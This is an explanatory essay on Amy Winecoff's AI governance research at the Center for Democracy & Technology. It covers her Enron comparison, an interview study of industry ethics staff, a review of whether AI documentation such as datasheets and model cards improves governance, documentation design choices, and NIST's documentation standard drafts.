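# Amy Winecoff's AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology

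## Who is Amy Winecoff, and what problem did her work at CDT address?

Amy Winecoff is a psychologist and former data scientist who studies how organisations control the risks of artificial intelligence. She did much of that work at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that has argued for civil rights and civil liberties in digital life since 1994. She worked in its AI Governance Lab, which CDT set up in 2023 to promote better practice among companies and governments. In March 2026 she moved to the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, according to the institute's *KGI welcomes Amy Winecoff as Senior Technologist* (2026).

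Miranda Bogen, the Lab's founding director and Winecoff's main co-author there, came from Meta, where she had been policy lead on fairness and policy manager on AI. When the Lab opened, she told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that most people can agree on the high-level concepts, but that whether a measure holds developers accountable depends on the details of implementation. Winecoff's work at CDT is largely about how to implement such measures.

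Winecoff earned a doctorate in psychology and neuroscience at Duke in 2014, researching motivation, emotion and decision-making, and taught at Bard College for two years. She then moved to industry, where she built recommender systems, the software that picks which products to show an online shopper. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology*, she recalls that the ethical problems her teams ran into were more often organisational than technical. A data scientist who saw a risk had no process for raising it. Academic remedies did not help much, because using them meant reading several papers and rebuilding the mathematics in the middle of a development cycle. From October 2020 she studied these pressures at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and at CDT she hoped to offer the practical guidance she had wanted in industry.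 Her work at CDT covered measuring AI harms, the organisations that have to act on such measurements and, above all, documentation.

### Records of an AI system

AI documentation means both written records about an AI system and the work of producing them. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a review of proposals and studies on the subject, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) sort the records by what they describe.

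A datasheet explains what each entry in a dataset represents, where the data came from, how people cleaned and labelled them, and which uses would be unwise. A model card summarizes the intended uses, test results and limits of a model, the component that turns inputs into predictions or text. How developers test a model matters as much as its score. Winecoff and Bogen imagine a music recommender whose developers scored it on how closely it matched listeners' existing tastes. That score is of little use to a team that wants to introduce listeners to new genres.

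AI products usually combine a model with other components, such as safety filters, other companies' software and a user interface, and a component can behave differently when combined with the rest. System records therefore describe the components together, sometimes with a diagram of how they connect. Process records cover people's work on the system, such as how they labelled the data, which legal or ethical reviews they held and what they did to reduce risks. In the research-paper version of their review, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), Winecoff and Bogen advise teams to record this work as it happens, because inspecting the finished system will not reveal it.

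The people who write documentation are its producers, and those who use it are its consumers. One team can be both, as when a compliance team reads the engineers' account of a system and then writes a note telling them where the company may not use it.

Documentation is different from transparency, which means making information available to those who need it. A company can keep complete records but show them to no outsiders, or publish a long report that omits the most relevant details in its internal files. A rule that only required companies to keep records could leave the public no better informed.

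### NIST's framework for managing risk

Records do a company little good unless someone is responsible for acting on them. The best-known American guide to that job is the AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Winters and Fergusson (2023) define each in a line in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, written for the advocacy group EPIC.

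For a company that sells software for screening job applicants, to *govern* is to set top-level policy and shape the organisation's culture, including deciding who answers for the software's risks and who may stop a launch. To *map* is to put risks and benefits in context by identifying which employers will use the software and which applicants it could hurt. To *measure* is to assess and quantify those risks, perhaps by comparing error rates for men and women. To *manage* is to act on the results by fixing the software, restricting its use or withdrawing it. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions under these headings are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence. Governing goes on throughout, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. NIST is now revising the framework.

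When NIST launched its AI Risk Management Framework, its director, Laurie Locascio, said the framework would help organisations that had committed to AI principles "to convert those principles into practice" (Nextgov, *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework*, 2023). A year later, Winecoff argued that companies still had to do most of that work themselves and that many were not organised to do it.

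### The Enron essay

In *What Today’s AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, an essay she wrote alone for Tech Policy Press in March 2024, Winecoff argues that AI companies publish principles such as fairness but invest far less in the culture and procedures needed to put them into practice. She sees them heading the same way as Enron, an American energy-trading company that collapsed in 2001 after years of fraudulent accounting. Enron's 1998 annual report had listed its values as respect, integrity, communication and excellence.

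A company that says it values fairness has to decide what a fair product would be. In her interview with Siegel Family Endowment, Winecoff says that one technologist who cares about equality may want everybody to have access to a product, while another may want people of different backgrounds to do equally well with it. She says choosing between them is uncomfortable because a concrete definition shows what the company is not prioritizing. Companies can't rely on NIST's framework to make the choice for them, since a misdiagnosis in healthcare and misinformation on social media call for different safeguards.

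For companies that find all this overwhelming, she recommends a maturity model, a business tool that helps an organisation judge what stage it has reached and plan the next one. In responsible AI (the industry's name for work on fairness, safety and similar concerns), the first stage is ethical awareness. Companies then develop guidelines and practices within individual teams, and eventually a risk culture across the whole organisation. The model is useful because it sets milestones, and a company can more easily notice that it has missed a milestone than that it has neglected a value. The Lab continued to work on the problem, and CDT's *September Newsletter* (2025) promotes a playbook of steps for putting responsible AI into practice.

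Winecoff wants AI companies to protect their internal critics, unlike Enron, where employees who questioned the accounts met with indifference or retaliation. She also wants companies to count risk work in bonuses, raises and promotions. She gives documentation as an example of work that suffers without such incentives. Practitioners see it as unrewarded, so they cut corners and the records end up wrong or incomplete.

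Oversight is another problem, because AI auditing has no profession-wide standards. A company can buy an audit that looks like scrutiny but misses the serious problems, which is known as "audit washing". Winecoff asks for professional and personal distance between auditors and the people whose technology they assess. Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, lacked that distance. Enron paid Andersen $25 million in 2000, and staff of the two firms celebrated birthdays and took holidays together. Winecoff also wants auditors to have enough access to examine a company's risk procedures, its applications and the algorithms and data underneath.

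In the Siegel interview, she adds an economic worry. Clients want audits that are good, cheap and fast, but can rarely have all three. Without an agreed definition of a good audit, a thorough firm comes under pressure to lower its quality to compete, which could lead to a "race to the bottom". The comparison with Enron is weaker here, because Andersen was expensive. But in both cases the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, and distance and access do not change that. Outside standards, which she also calls for, at least give someone else a way to tell a bad audit from a good one.

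Winecoff writes that risk teams inside companies often lack the authority to force a change and end up helping the product teams that welcome them instead of those that most need help. She wants leaders to give risk teams power in proportion to the risk. The suggested actions that accompany NIST's framework, as Winters and Fergusson list them, already include checking that testers and overseers have enough independence and resources, but companies don't have to do this.

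Her last recommendation is about groupthink. Enron's executives shared a belief in free markets that shaped hiring, promotion and company retreats, and Winecoff thinks it kept them from seeing their own weaknesses. AI companies that recruit from their own social circles face a similar risk. She offers little support for this recommendation, saying only that mixed viewpoints may lead to better solutions and giving no example of a company where they did.

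### How far the comparison holds

Enron's collapse centred on accounting fraud, which broke existing rules. An AI company can release a harmful product without breaking any settled rule, as Winecoff accepts when she writes that AI companies may escape legal consequences. Enron's conduct also destroyed the company itself, whereas biased hiring software hurts applicants and may make money for its developer for years. That weakens the essay's appeal to companies' self-interest. Winecoff is more guarded in the interview, where she says that ethical practice is sometimes good business and sometimes not, and she thinks regulation is necessary when it is not.

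More basically, the evidence is one collapsed company, which cannot show that culture causes harm, let alone harm from AI. Showing this would require looking at competitive, risk-seeking firms that did not collapse and cautious ones that did, and the essay includes neither.

A sceptic might also say that Enron had dishonest executives and that the lesson is to hire honest ones. Winecoff has a reply to this. She grants that in some scandals, such as the one at the blood-testing company Theranos, the people involved knew perfectly well that their product was not real. At Enron, she says, smaller unethical and illegal steps accumulated over time. To blame bad people is to assume that others in the same posts would have acted differently, and she doubts it, because an organisation that pushes everyone towards one outcome makes it hard for anyone to resist. She does not say that individuals are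 irrelevant. (The interviewer did not press her. Siegel Family Endowment is among the Lab's funders, as Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* reported, and Winecoff held one of its fellowships.)

If Winecoff is right that organisational pressure matters more than character, then hiring people who care about ethics should, by itself, do little to change a company's products. That prediction can be tested, and Winecoff had already worked on a study relevant to it.

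### "Minimum Viable Ethics"

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 US-based professionals who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The research was done at Princeton but came out after Winecoff had moved to CDT. Archana Ahlawat of Princeton conducted the interviews between February and July 2023 with the approval of the university's ethics board, and a résumé from Winecoff's Princeton years lists the paper as submitted.

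Most participants were engineers or product managers. Twenty-one were full-time employees and five were contractors or volunteers. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to other businesses. Ahlawat found them through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and referrals, and spoke to each for 30 to 60 minutes. She and Winecoff separately labelled the themes in ten interviews and discussed their differences, then Ahlawat labelled the rest.

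These staff got their influence mainly from the law. One participant said that a single lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement can override any amount of disagreement among executives. Staff also succeeded by presenting ethical problems as product defects, such as a language model making things up in ways that would put customers off. Public crises and elections gave them more freedom to act than usual. They gained more lasting influence through required reviews before release, support from senior executives, and fairness metrics built into the software that engineers already used to test product changes.

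Even so, ethics staff didn't control the product. They could measure a problem fairly freely, since measuring it disrupted nobody's plans, but fixing it might delay a launch or remove a feature that the product team wanted to sell. Product teams worked to goals of two weeks to three months and considered the harms speculative. An applied scientist who had three months to work on a major product before launch recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This scientist's company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. It would presumably score well on a maturity model, which suggests that a company can adopt more ethics procedures without giving its ethics staff any power.

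The teams were fragile. Companies laid off several participants before or after the interviews, and at one company a volunteer took over some of the work of a senior ethics employee who had lost their job.

This kind of influence also narrows the work. The paper's title plays on the "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company will release. Problems that were neither legal risks nor product flaws rarely got attention. One manager said there was "virtually no way" to start fairness work that addressed no legal risk and would significantly hurt the product. Some teams shifted to compliance, leaving too few resources for explainability and user control, and projects for small groups of users were hard to justify. Ahlawat and colleagues want regulators to set specific standards with real penalties, because vague rules let companies decide what compliance means.

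Winecoff calls for more authority, but several participants saw themselves as providers of information and believed that product managers should make the final decision. They may have adapted to having little power, as the paper notes, but some seemed sincere.

These findings fit her view of organisations, but the evidence has limits. The participants were describing their own influence. Ahlawat did not interview the product teams that turned them down, and nobody independently checked which products had changed. A sample of 26 people, some recruited through referrals, cannot show how common these experiences are.

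A later and broader review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. The recent studies describe specialised jobs and routine fairness testing, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets, much as Winecoff had urged. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. That count includes studies from as far back as 2019, so on its own it is weak evidence about current practice, but studies from 2024 and 2025 still report complaints about small teams and too little time to test properly.

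These studies share the weakness of "Minimum Viable Ethics", since 106 of them rely on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. They do support the importance of the law, as practitioners again say that existing or expected regulation is a powerful way to win investment. But Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

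## Does documenting an AI system improve how it is governed?

Some companies now reward employees for good documentation, presumably because they expect better records to lead to better-run AI systems. Winecoff and Bogen examined that expectation in their review, which CDT published in September 2024. A revised version appeared in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They used other researchers' proposals and findings to work out how documentation could improve governance and what might keep it from doing so. They did not run an experiment or follow a company as it introduced documentation.

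### The review and its sample

Winecoff and Bogen used purposeful sampling, choosing the most informative publications rather than collecting every one that met preset criteria. They started with a systematic review of documentation methods relevant to EU regulation and the references behind ABOUT ML, a Partnership on AI documentation project. They then followed citations, asked experts in industry and universities, and searched the archives of two computing conferences for terms such as "datasheet" and "model card". The revised paper covers 37 proposed frameworks, meaning templates or procedures for writing documentation, and 14 other publications with empirical findings.

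Winecoff labelled the relevant points in each publication, and the two of them grouped the labels into themes. For example, "identify intended purpose" and "specify out of scope uses" both went under the theme of informing people who later use a system. They stopped adding publications when new ones yielded no new themes. That is a reasonable stopping point for listing the ways documentation might help or fail, but the method does not measure how often each one happens or how large the effect is. They accept that other researchers might have picked different publications or read the same ones differently.

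The count of empirical studies is slightly off. The CDT report gives 21 and the revised paper 22, the addition being "Minimum Viable Ethics". But the paper's own list of publications contains only 21, because the text counts eight frameworks that came with empirical evidence and the list identifies seven. Sorted by type of evaluation, the 51 publications on that list look like this:

| Type of evaluation | Publications |
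|---|---|
| Feasibility analysis only | 26 |
| No evaluation | 4 |
| Study of practitioners in a research setting | 11 |
| Study of practitioners at work (one also examined published documents) | 7 |
| Study of published documents only | 3 |

In a feasibility analysis, someone, usually the framework's inventor, fills in the template for a real or imaginary dataset, model or system. This shows that a person can complete the template, but not that a hurried engineer would complete it accurately, that a colleague would understand the result, or that anyone would change a product because of it. Winecoff and Bogen point out that people with less motivation or knowledge than the inventors might not do as well. Thirty of the 37 frameworks had only a feasibility analysis or no evaluation, although other researchers later tested some of them, including the datasheet.

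Winecoff and Bogen drew four theories of change from this material, or proposed causal paths from documentation to better governance. They also found four obstacles, some of which mainly affect one path while others apply more generally.

### Informing the people who use a system later

A team that takes over a dataset or a model does not know everything its makers knew. It might train a model on personal data without realising that the people in it never consented, and find out only when the company's lawyers forbid the product. A datasheet could have warned the team. Practitioners say they value documentation partly because it helps them avoid such problems.

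Documents often leave out such warnings, though. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43%, had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. A keyword search for the sections in each card found that 74.3% of cards described the model's training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, with 47% including an evaluation section.

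Winecoff and Bogen cite this study for the statement that less than 30% of model cards contain evaluation results. That is true, but it suggests a higher share than the study supports. The closest figure in the study, 26.9%, is a share of the evaluation sections, not of all cards. If 15.4% of cards had such a section and 26.9% of those sections gave results, about 4% of cards reported results there. The true figure may be higher, since software that searches for keywords and themes will miss results that a developer presented in an unusual way.

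These numbers describe 2022. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90% included evaluation metrics, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs. The sample is far smaller than the earlier one and the scoring was different, so the rise from 15% to over 90% doesn't measure progress. The newer result is still a good reason not to quote the older figure as a description of model cards today. Counting sections also doesn't show whether a card covers the right things. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) notes that three other studies of model cards never compared the cards' contents with AI ethics guidelines.

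Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card changes what users do. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models that got no new card as a comparison group to account for changes that affected every model. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group.

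The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both batches. More downloads also don't mean better governance, since a card that accurately described a model's dangers might rightly lead fewer people to download it.

Winecoff and Bogen attribute incomplete records mainly to poor incentives, as Winecoff did in the Enron essay. They add that producers do the work while consumers get most of the benefit. Researchers have found practitioners copying text from the records of other systems and leaving questions blank instead of looking up the answers. The Hugging Face cards fit this explanation. Of the 639 that covered environmental impact, 542 had text that model-building software appears to have inserted automatically, so few developers had written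 about it themselves. However, these cards are public and some are by open-source enthusiasts, while the review is mainly about records inside companies, which may be more complete.

### Helping teams work together

Engineers, designers, product managers and lawyers each know part of an AI system, and a shared document gives them something to discuss. Many practitioners seem to use documentation this way. In the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, practitioners often skimmed a document and then asked for a meeting, and user-experience designers often preferred talking to the data scientists. If people work this way, an incomplete document can still be useful as long as it helps a newcomer ask better questions.

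The best evidence comes from teams that discussed the documentation together. Winecoff and Bogen describe work by Pushkarna and colleagues in which data documentation helped teams think about gender as a social category and decide together how to label it in a dataset. In this case documentation contributed to a decision about a system, which most of the studies do not show. However, Pushkarna and colleagues were evaluating a format they had proposed themselves.

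Organisations that build on an AI model often can't talk to the people who developed it. For example, a firm that builds medical software on another company's general-purpose model (one that many organisations adapt to different tasks) usually cannot question the engineers who trained it. If the documentation leaves something out, the firm has to guess or run its own tests. The original developers cannot foresee every use and may leave out a risk that matters in a hospital.

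Even inside one company, documentation can confuse the people it is meant to help. In a study by Crisan and colleagues, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners failed to identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Drawing on a workshop that CDT held in June 2024, Winecoff and Bogen warn that this can make later documentation worse, because producers who see details causing misunderstandings may start to omit those details.

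### Prompting ethical deliberation

Documentation might also make people think about harm. An engineer who has to state whether a dataset contains sensitive data may notice that it does, and a colleague who reads the answer may decide not to use the dataset.

Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), tested how documentation affects its readers, in an experiment that was also published as a paper in 2021. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers also received 171 photographs to consider as training data. Boyd had deliberately unbalanced the set, so that 89% of the images appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet.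 Everyone then spent about 25 minutes planning an approach while thinking aloud.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of those seven first did so while reading the datasheet. One engineer had been dismissing much of it as irrelevant to the task, but began to feel uncomfortable after reaching a question about the effects on the people in the photographs.

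With so few people, the difference could be luck. If datasheets made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 22% by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named one of the problems when Boyd interviewed them afterwards, though five did so only after a direct question about ethics. Boyd accepts that some may have noticed a problem earlier but thought it was off topic. If so, a datasheet may work by making ethics seem part of the job, which would still be useful.

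The datasheet was also unusually good. Boyd, who wrote it, stated in it that the images were mostly of white men and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. At about that time, fewer than one in five cards on Hugging Face had a section on limitations. So the experiment tests the effect of a candid datasheet, a kind of documentation many readers never see.

Winecoff and Bogen add that engineers in both groups struggled to make concrete plans. The dissertation is less definite. Boyd recorded too few unprompted decisions to compare the groups, and most engineers did suggest a remedy for the unbalanced data when asked. Their remedies conflicted, and some were poor. Two engineers considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one then decided against it. All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet, which is slight evidence that the datasheet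 helped with decisions too.

Less is known about the effect on people who write documentation. Shen and colleagues studied Wikipedia communities that discussed competing values while writing model cards, and found that the process led to better-informed decisions. But Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners misunderstand how bias arises and wrongly record that it isn't relevant to their work. Others leave out ethical concerns because they feel unqualified to predict how people will use a system, or because they worry that a written warning will give readers a false sense of security. Some may fear that an outsider will use the document against the company.

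Noticing a problem does not give anyone the power to fix it, as the ethics staff in "Minimum Viable Ethics" found. For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021), Miceli, Yang and colleagues did fieldwork at two data-processing companies and conducted 34 interviews with people in the industry. In Winecoff and Bogen's summary, business demands largely determined how the organisation documented its data, regardless of what the workers or the people in the data believed. Workers who reflected on the labels knew that identity is complicated, but the organisation still sorted people into fixed racial categories that could not overlap.

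Evidence from two companies cannot show how common this is. Miceli and colleagues still argue that documentation can help expose the power structures that shape data, if it covers the working relationships and routines behind a dataset. But the companies with the power also decide what gets documented.

### Improving development and governance generally

The fourth path is the least specific. Having to justify a choice in writing may make engineers choose more carefully. A searchable record lets one team reuse another's dataset, or learn that somebody has already tried an idea and failed. It may also reveal a problem before release, when engineers can fix it without disrupting a product people already use.

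In the CDT report, Winecoff and Bogen write that the evidence "largely supports" such wider benefits, with some caveats. They were right to drop that sentence from the revised paper, because much of the support consists of framework authors' predictions and practitioners' opinions from interviews. Practitioners say one of the main benefits of documentation is that it makes datasets and models easier to search for. They are well placed to know whether documentation saves them time, but less so to know whether it makes their company's products safer.

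The obstacle is that documentation fits poorly with practitioners' everyday work. Bhat and colleagues found that practitioners who had to write documentation in a separate tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations than those who could write it in the software they already used. Such errors can spread to every team that relies on the documentation. If it gives the wrong licence for a model, for example, those teams may break the real licence terms without knowing.

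Documentation also has a wider benefit, supported by some newer evidence: it allows outside scrutiny. *TEDI* (2025) lists 143 questions about a dataset that a reader can answer from its documentation and that others can check. The researchers applied them to more than 100 multimodal datasets, which combine material such as images and text, and concluded that many in common use do not meet minimum ethical standards. They needed the documentation to do this, although they also found that current ways of documenting datasets make comparison difficult. Such findings do not show whether anyone later repairs or withdraws a dataset.

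### How far the evidence supports a causal claim

To show that documentation improves governance, researchers would have to compare similar teams with and without it and measure a meaningful outcome, such as how many serious problems each team fixed before release. Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that evidence linking documentation directly to better governance is limited. Their own evidence is indirect, since they did not study any framework in use. Most of the findings they collected also come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether a company's documentation improved with practice. Winecoff and Bogen also pooled very different kinds of documentation. A datasheet for speech recordings may work quite differently from a description of a whole system, so readers can infer little about one from good evidence for the other.

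A larger survey of companies would not settle whether documentation improves governance. A company with committed leaders and a well-funded risk team will probably write good documentation and also fix more problems, even if the documents have no effect. The Hugging Face data have a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues found that model cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for cards in general. A good card may attract users, but developers may also put more work into documenting a model that is already popular.

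Boyd's study and the one by Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the documentation themselves. But Boyd measured how engineers talked during a short exercise, and Liang and colleagues measured how often people downloaded a model. Neither measure shows whether documentation leads a company to delay or withdraw a product. The evidence therefore supports only a narrow causal claim, that a candid datasheet may make some readers more likely to raise an ethical problem, and that claim rests on 23 people. Both versions of the review nevertheless describe effective documentation as essential for managing AI risks.

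Winecoff and Bogen have a possible defence, because they present documentation as a foundation for other work, such as audits and risk reviews. If auditors need records to do their job, then records matter even if they achieve nothing alone. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because anyone can blame a failure on something else the company lacked.

The evidence for the obstacles to documentation is stronger. Interviews are a sensible way to find out why people neglect a task, and practitioners in separate studies gave similar reasons. But this evidence does not show that removing the obstacles would improve governance. If a company paid its engineers to write thorough records, the records might improve without any change to its products.

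## How should AI documentation be designed, and what should a standard require?

Winecoff and Bogen describe five choices an organisation faces when it documents its AI systems: a standard or a custom format, one document or several, static or interactive pages, a short record or an exhaustive one, and manual or automated writing. The choices overlap. For example, a short guide for nurses is also a custom document.

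To illustrate them, suppose a hospital adapts another company's general-purpose model to summarise patient notes for doctors starting a shift. This example is not from Winecoff and Bogen's work.

### Standard or custom

A standard format puts the same information in the same place, so staff can compare two models or find a dataset that has already passed a review. It also helps the people filling it in, who are often unsure how much detail to give. If some questions have fixed answers, software can act on them, for example by scheduling a privacy review whenever someone records that a dataset contains patient data. But a standard format can oversimplify. It may call for a safeguard that does not suit the system, or miss a risk that nobody thought to list.

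A custom format can cover what matters in a particular field. Winecoff and Bogen point out that it matters where health data come from because different clinics serve different patients, whereas code works in much the same way wherever it was written. Practitioners seem to want some of this freedom. In one study, they added technical details to a standard form even though they were told not to.

Winecoff and Bogen suggest combining a fixed structure with modules that a team can add or drop. A hospital, for example, could use one form for all its AI systems and add a section on clinical notes, stating which wards' notes it used for testing and which it left out.

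### One document or several

Different readers look for different things in documentation. When researchers developed a documentation format for health data, machine-learning experts cared most about what a dataset contained. Healthcare experts wanted to know whether a physician or a laboratory test had produced each diagnosis, where staff had collected the data and how they had calibrated the equipment. Readers also need to know what they can do about a problem in their own role, since a compliance team cannot change the code and a data scientist does not conduct legal reviews.

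Winecoff and Bogen cite the confusion that Crisan and colleagues found among non-technical practitioners as a reason to write separately for such readers. The finding supports testing documents on the people who will use them, but it does not show that a separate version would have worked better. Simpler wording may not be enough, because non-technical readers in another study still had trouble with measures of accuracy.

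Every extra version takes time to write and update, and readers may not know which one is authoritative. For teams short of time, Winecoff and Bogen suggest a single good document that shows the date of its last update. The hospital probably needs two documents, a technical record and a one-page guide for doctors, with one person responsible for updating both whenever the model changes.

### Static or interactive

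Interactive documentation can serve several kinds of reader. A manager can read the outline of a system diagram while an engineer clicks on a component for the details. Some tools also let readers type an input and see the model's output. Winecoff and Bogen cite three studies in which interactive features helped people, particularly non-technical people, understand a model. They think such tools are especially useful for general-purpose models, which behave differently from one use to another.

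These pages cost more to build, and badly organised ones can overwhelm readers. A static document is cheaper and gives everyone the same information, which makes it easier to discuss.

The hospital could let doctors try the model on invented notes. Doctors would quickly learn what its summaries look like, but they might also come to trust it too much. If the model leaves out an allergy in one summary out of 500, a doctor who tries ten notes will almost certainly not see the error. The tool would need to show the hospital's own test results alongside the summaries.

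### Short or exhaustive

People do not read long documents patiently. A participant in the study by Crisan and colleagues said of having to search for information, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds." Readers given too much information may also focus on some details and neglect others, especially when they are in a hurry.

Long documents also take a lot of time to write. Winecoff and Bogen cite early case studies by Bender and Friedman in which one detailed dataset record took two to three hours to complete, not counting the time spent gathering information. At that rate, a company with 1,000 datasets would need 2,000 to 3,000 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person, before any updates. Winecoff and Bogen worry that spreading effort across so many records would take attention away from the riskiest systems.

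But a short record may omit a detail that only some users need. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of a dataset that follows patients for a year. A team predicting how patients' health will change needs to know how the timestamps were assigned, while a team sorting patients into broad groups can mostly ignore them. The hospital also needs to know, because if a timestamp shows when a nurse typed a note and not when the event happened, the summary could place a rash before the drug that caused it. The hospital's guide for doctors should therefore start with the few errors most likely to hurt a patient, and the technical record should explain the timestamps.

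### Manual or automated

Software can extract some facts directly from a system, such as the amount of data, the model's settings and the code libraries it uses. This keeps the facts current and spares people from having to remember them months later. An official tool also makes it less likely that busy staff will automate a tedious form themselves, using methods that nobody has checked.

Winecoff and Bogen warn that an error in an automated documentation process can return with every update, so it may do more harm than a person's mistake. Automation also removes the chance to reflect, so some researchers want people to complete documentation by hand even where software could do it. Software often cannot extract the most important facts, such as why somebody created a dataset, which may help a later user more than another chart of its contents.

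For the hospital, the information might divide like this:

| Source | Illustrative facts |
|---|---|
| Software can extract | Model version and settings; code libraries; number and length of the notes processed; date of the last change |
| Hospital staff must explain | Why the hospital wants summaries; why it chose this model; which errors it will not accept; who approved the system and who can switch it off |
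| Only the supplier knows | Where the training data came from; what the supplier filtered out; which tests it ran but did not publish; why it changed the model in an update |

The hospital can test the model on its own notes to learn some of what the supplier hasn't disclosed, such as how often summaries omit an allergy. But testing would not show whether the patients whose records may have been used to train the model had consented, or whether the supplier had already seen a problem and decided to accept it.

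The hospital has to test what it has built, however good the supplier's documents are. The supplier would not know how this hospital's doctors abbreviate drug names, and Winecoff and Bogen note that safeguards in a general-purpose model may stop working once somebody adapts it. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of such models to give some technical documentation to the companies that build on them, but Winecoff and Bogen's revised paper cites research suggesting that the original model's properties may not be relevant to the finished product.

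### The CDT report's recommendations

The CDT report recommends that organisations decide what they want documentation to achieve before choosing a format. A company that starts with an existing template may answer questions that nobody there needs answered. Winecoff and Bogen want companies to set measures of success and check them regularly. They also ask policymakers to design legal requirements around specific goals.

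Next, the company should be realistic about time and staff. A short, accurate record is better than a long one full of copied text. If readers need information that the engineers cannot supply, the company should add someone to their team who can. It should also plan where to store documents, connect the writing to the tools engineers already use, and have somebody review the documents for accuracy and clarity.

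On four of the five design choices, Winecoff and Bogen state a preference:

- Use a standard format by default and depart from it only for a good reason.
- Start with the core information, then ask readers what is missing or unnecessary.
- Automate the extraction of facts, and have people write a limited amount of explanation.
- Consider interactive pages, particularly for general-purpose models.

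They tell companies to identify the most important readers and find out what those readers need, but do not say whether to write one document or several.

They are cautious about relying on documentation to prompt ethical reflection. They think a document will be more useful if it records concrete properties, such as personal information in a dataset, than if it asks engineers to speculate about harm. If a problem could have legal consequences, as unfair treatment might, the company should tell staff how to identify and describe it. Companies also need to teach people about AI's harms in other ways, because filling in a form doesn't give people knowledge they lack.

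These recommendations are sensible, but largely judgements about what should work. Winecoff and Bogen seem to have become more careful about this. Their revised paper presents much of the same material as directions for research, including how far to standardise documents and how best to document general-purpose models. They also ask researchers to look for design choices that backfire. For example, an interactive page that helps a nurse might slow down an engineer who only wants one number.

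### NIST's outline and CDT's response

If every supplier makes these choices separately, the hospital will have to learn a new format for each model it considers. A shared standard could prevent that. In March 2025, NIST announced a project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards prepared with public comments. NIST plans to submit the finished drafts to a private-sector committee, which may propose them to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. NIST would then be one participant among many, and companies could choose whether to follow the result.

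NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), released that September, proposed templates for public documentation of datasets and models. It left out documentation of whole AI systems, despite substantial interest, because NIST decided that such documentation was less thoroughly studied and less widely used, and so not ready for a standard. The outline covered governance only where it concerned documentation, and referred readers elsewhere for the rest.

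CDT objected to both decisions. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarized CDT's comments in *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT argued that many of AI's most serious risks come from how components interact, and that governance decisions affect how a model behaves. CADE quotes Bogen and does not mention Winecoff, so these are best read as CDT's positions rather than Winecoff's own, although they are close to what she and Bogen had written.

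The hospital example shows why CDT's point about systems matters. A model might summarise notes well in a test but fail in use because the records software cuts off long notes before the model receives them. Accurate documentation of the model and its training data would not reveal the problem.

But NIST had a reason for waiting, and Winecoff and Bogen's own research supports it. CDT told NIST that it had found multiple frameworks for documenting systems. Of the 37 frameworks listed in CDT's report, eight are mainly about systems. Seven of those had only a feasibility analysis, and the eighth had no evaluation. Every framework listed as tested with practitioners by its inventors was for datasets or models. So the evidence shows that researchers are interested in system documentation, but not yet which format a standard should adopt. CDT's fallback request was easier to justify. It asked NIST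 to at least acknowledge the importance of systems and promise to work on them, and the outline had already called system documentation "a natural future extension".

### The July 2026 draft

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, turned the outline into a full draft, known as NIST AI 300-1. It matches some of CDT's requests and not others:

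| CDT's request | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Address whole systems, or commit to doing so later | Covers datasets and models only, and leaves systems to "future work" |
| Treat governance more fully | Recommends a governance field for datasets and models, but does not require it |
| Separate the data used for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation | Recommends listing the datasets, with a separate entry for each use |
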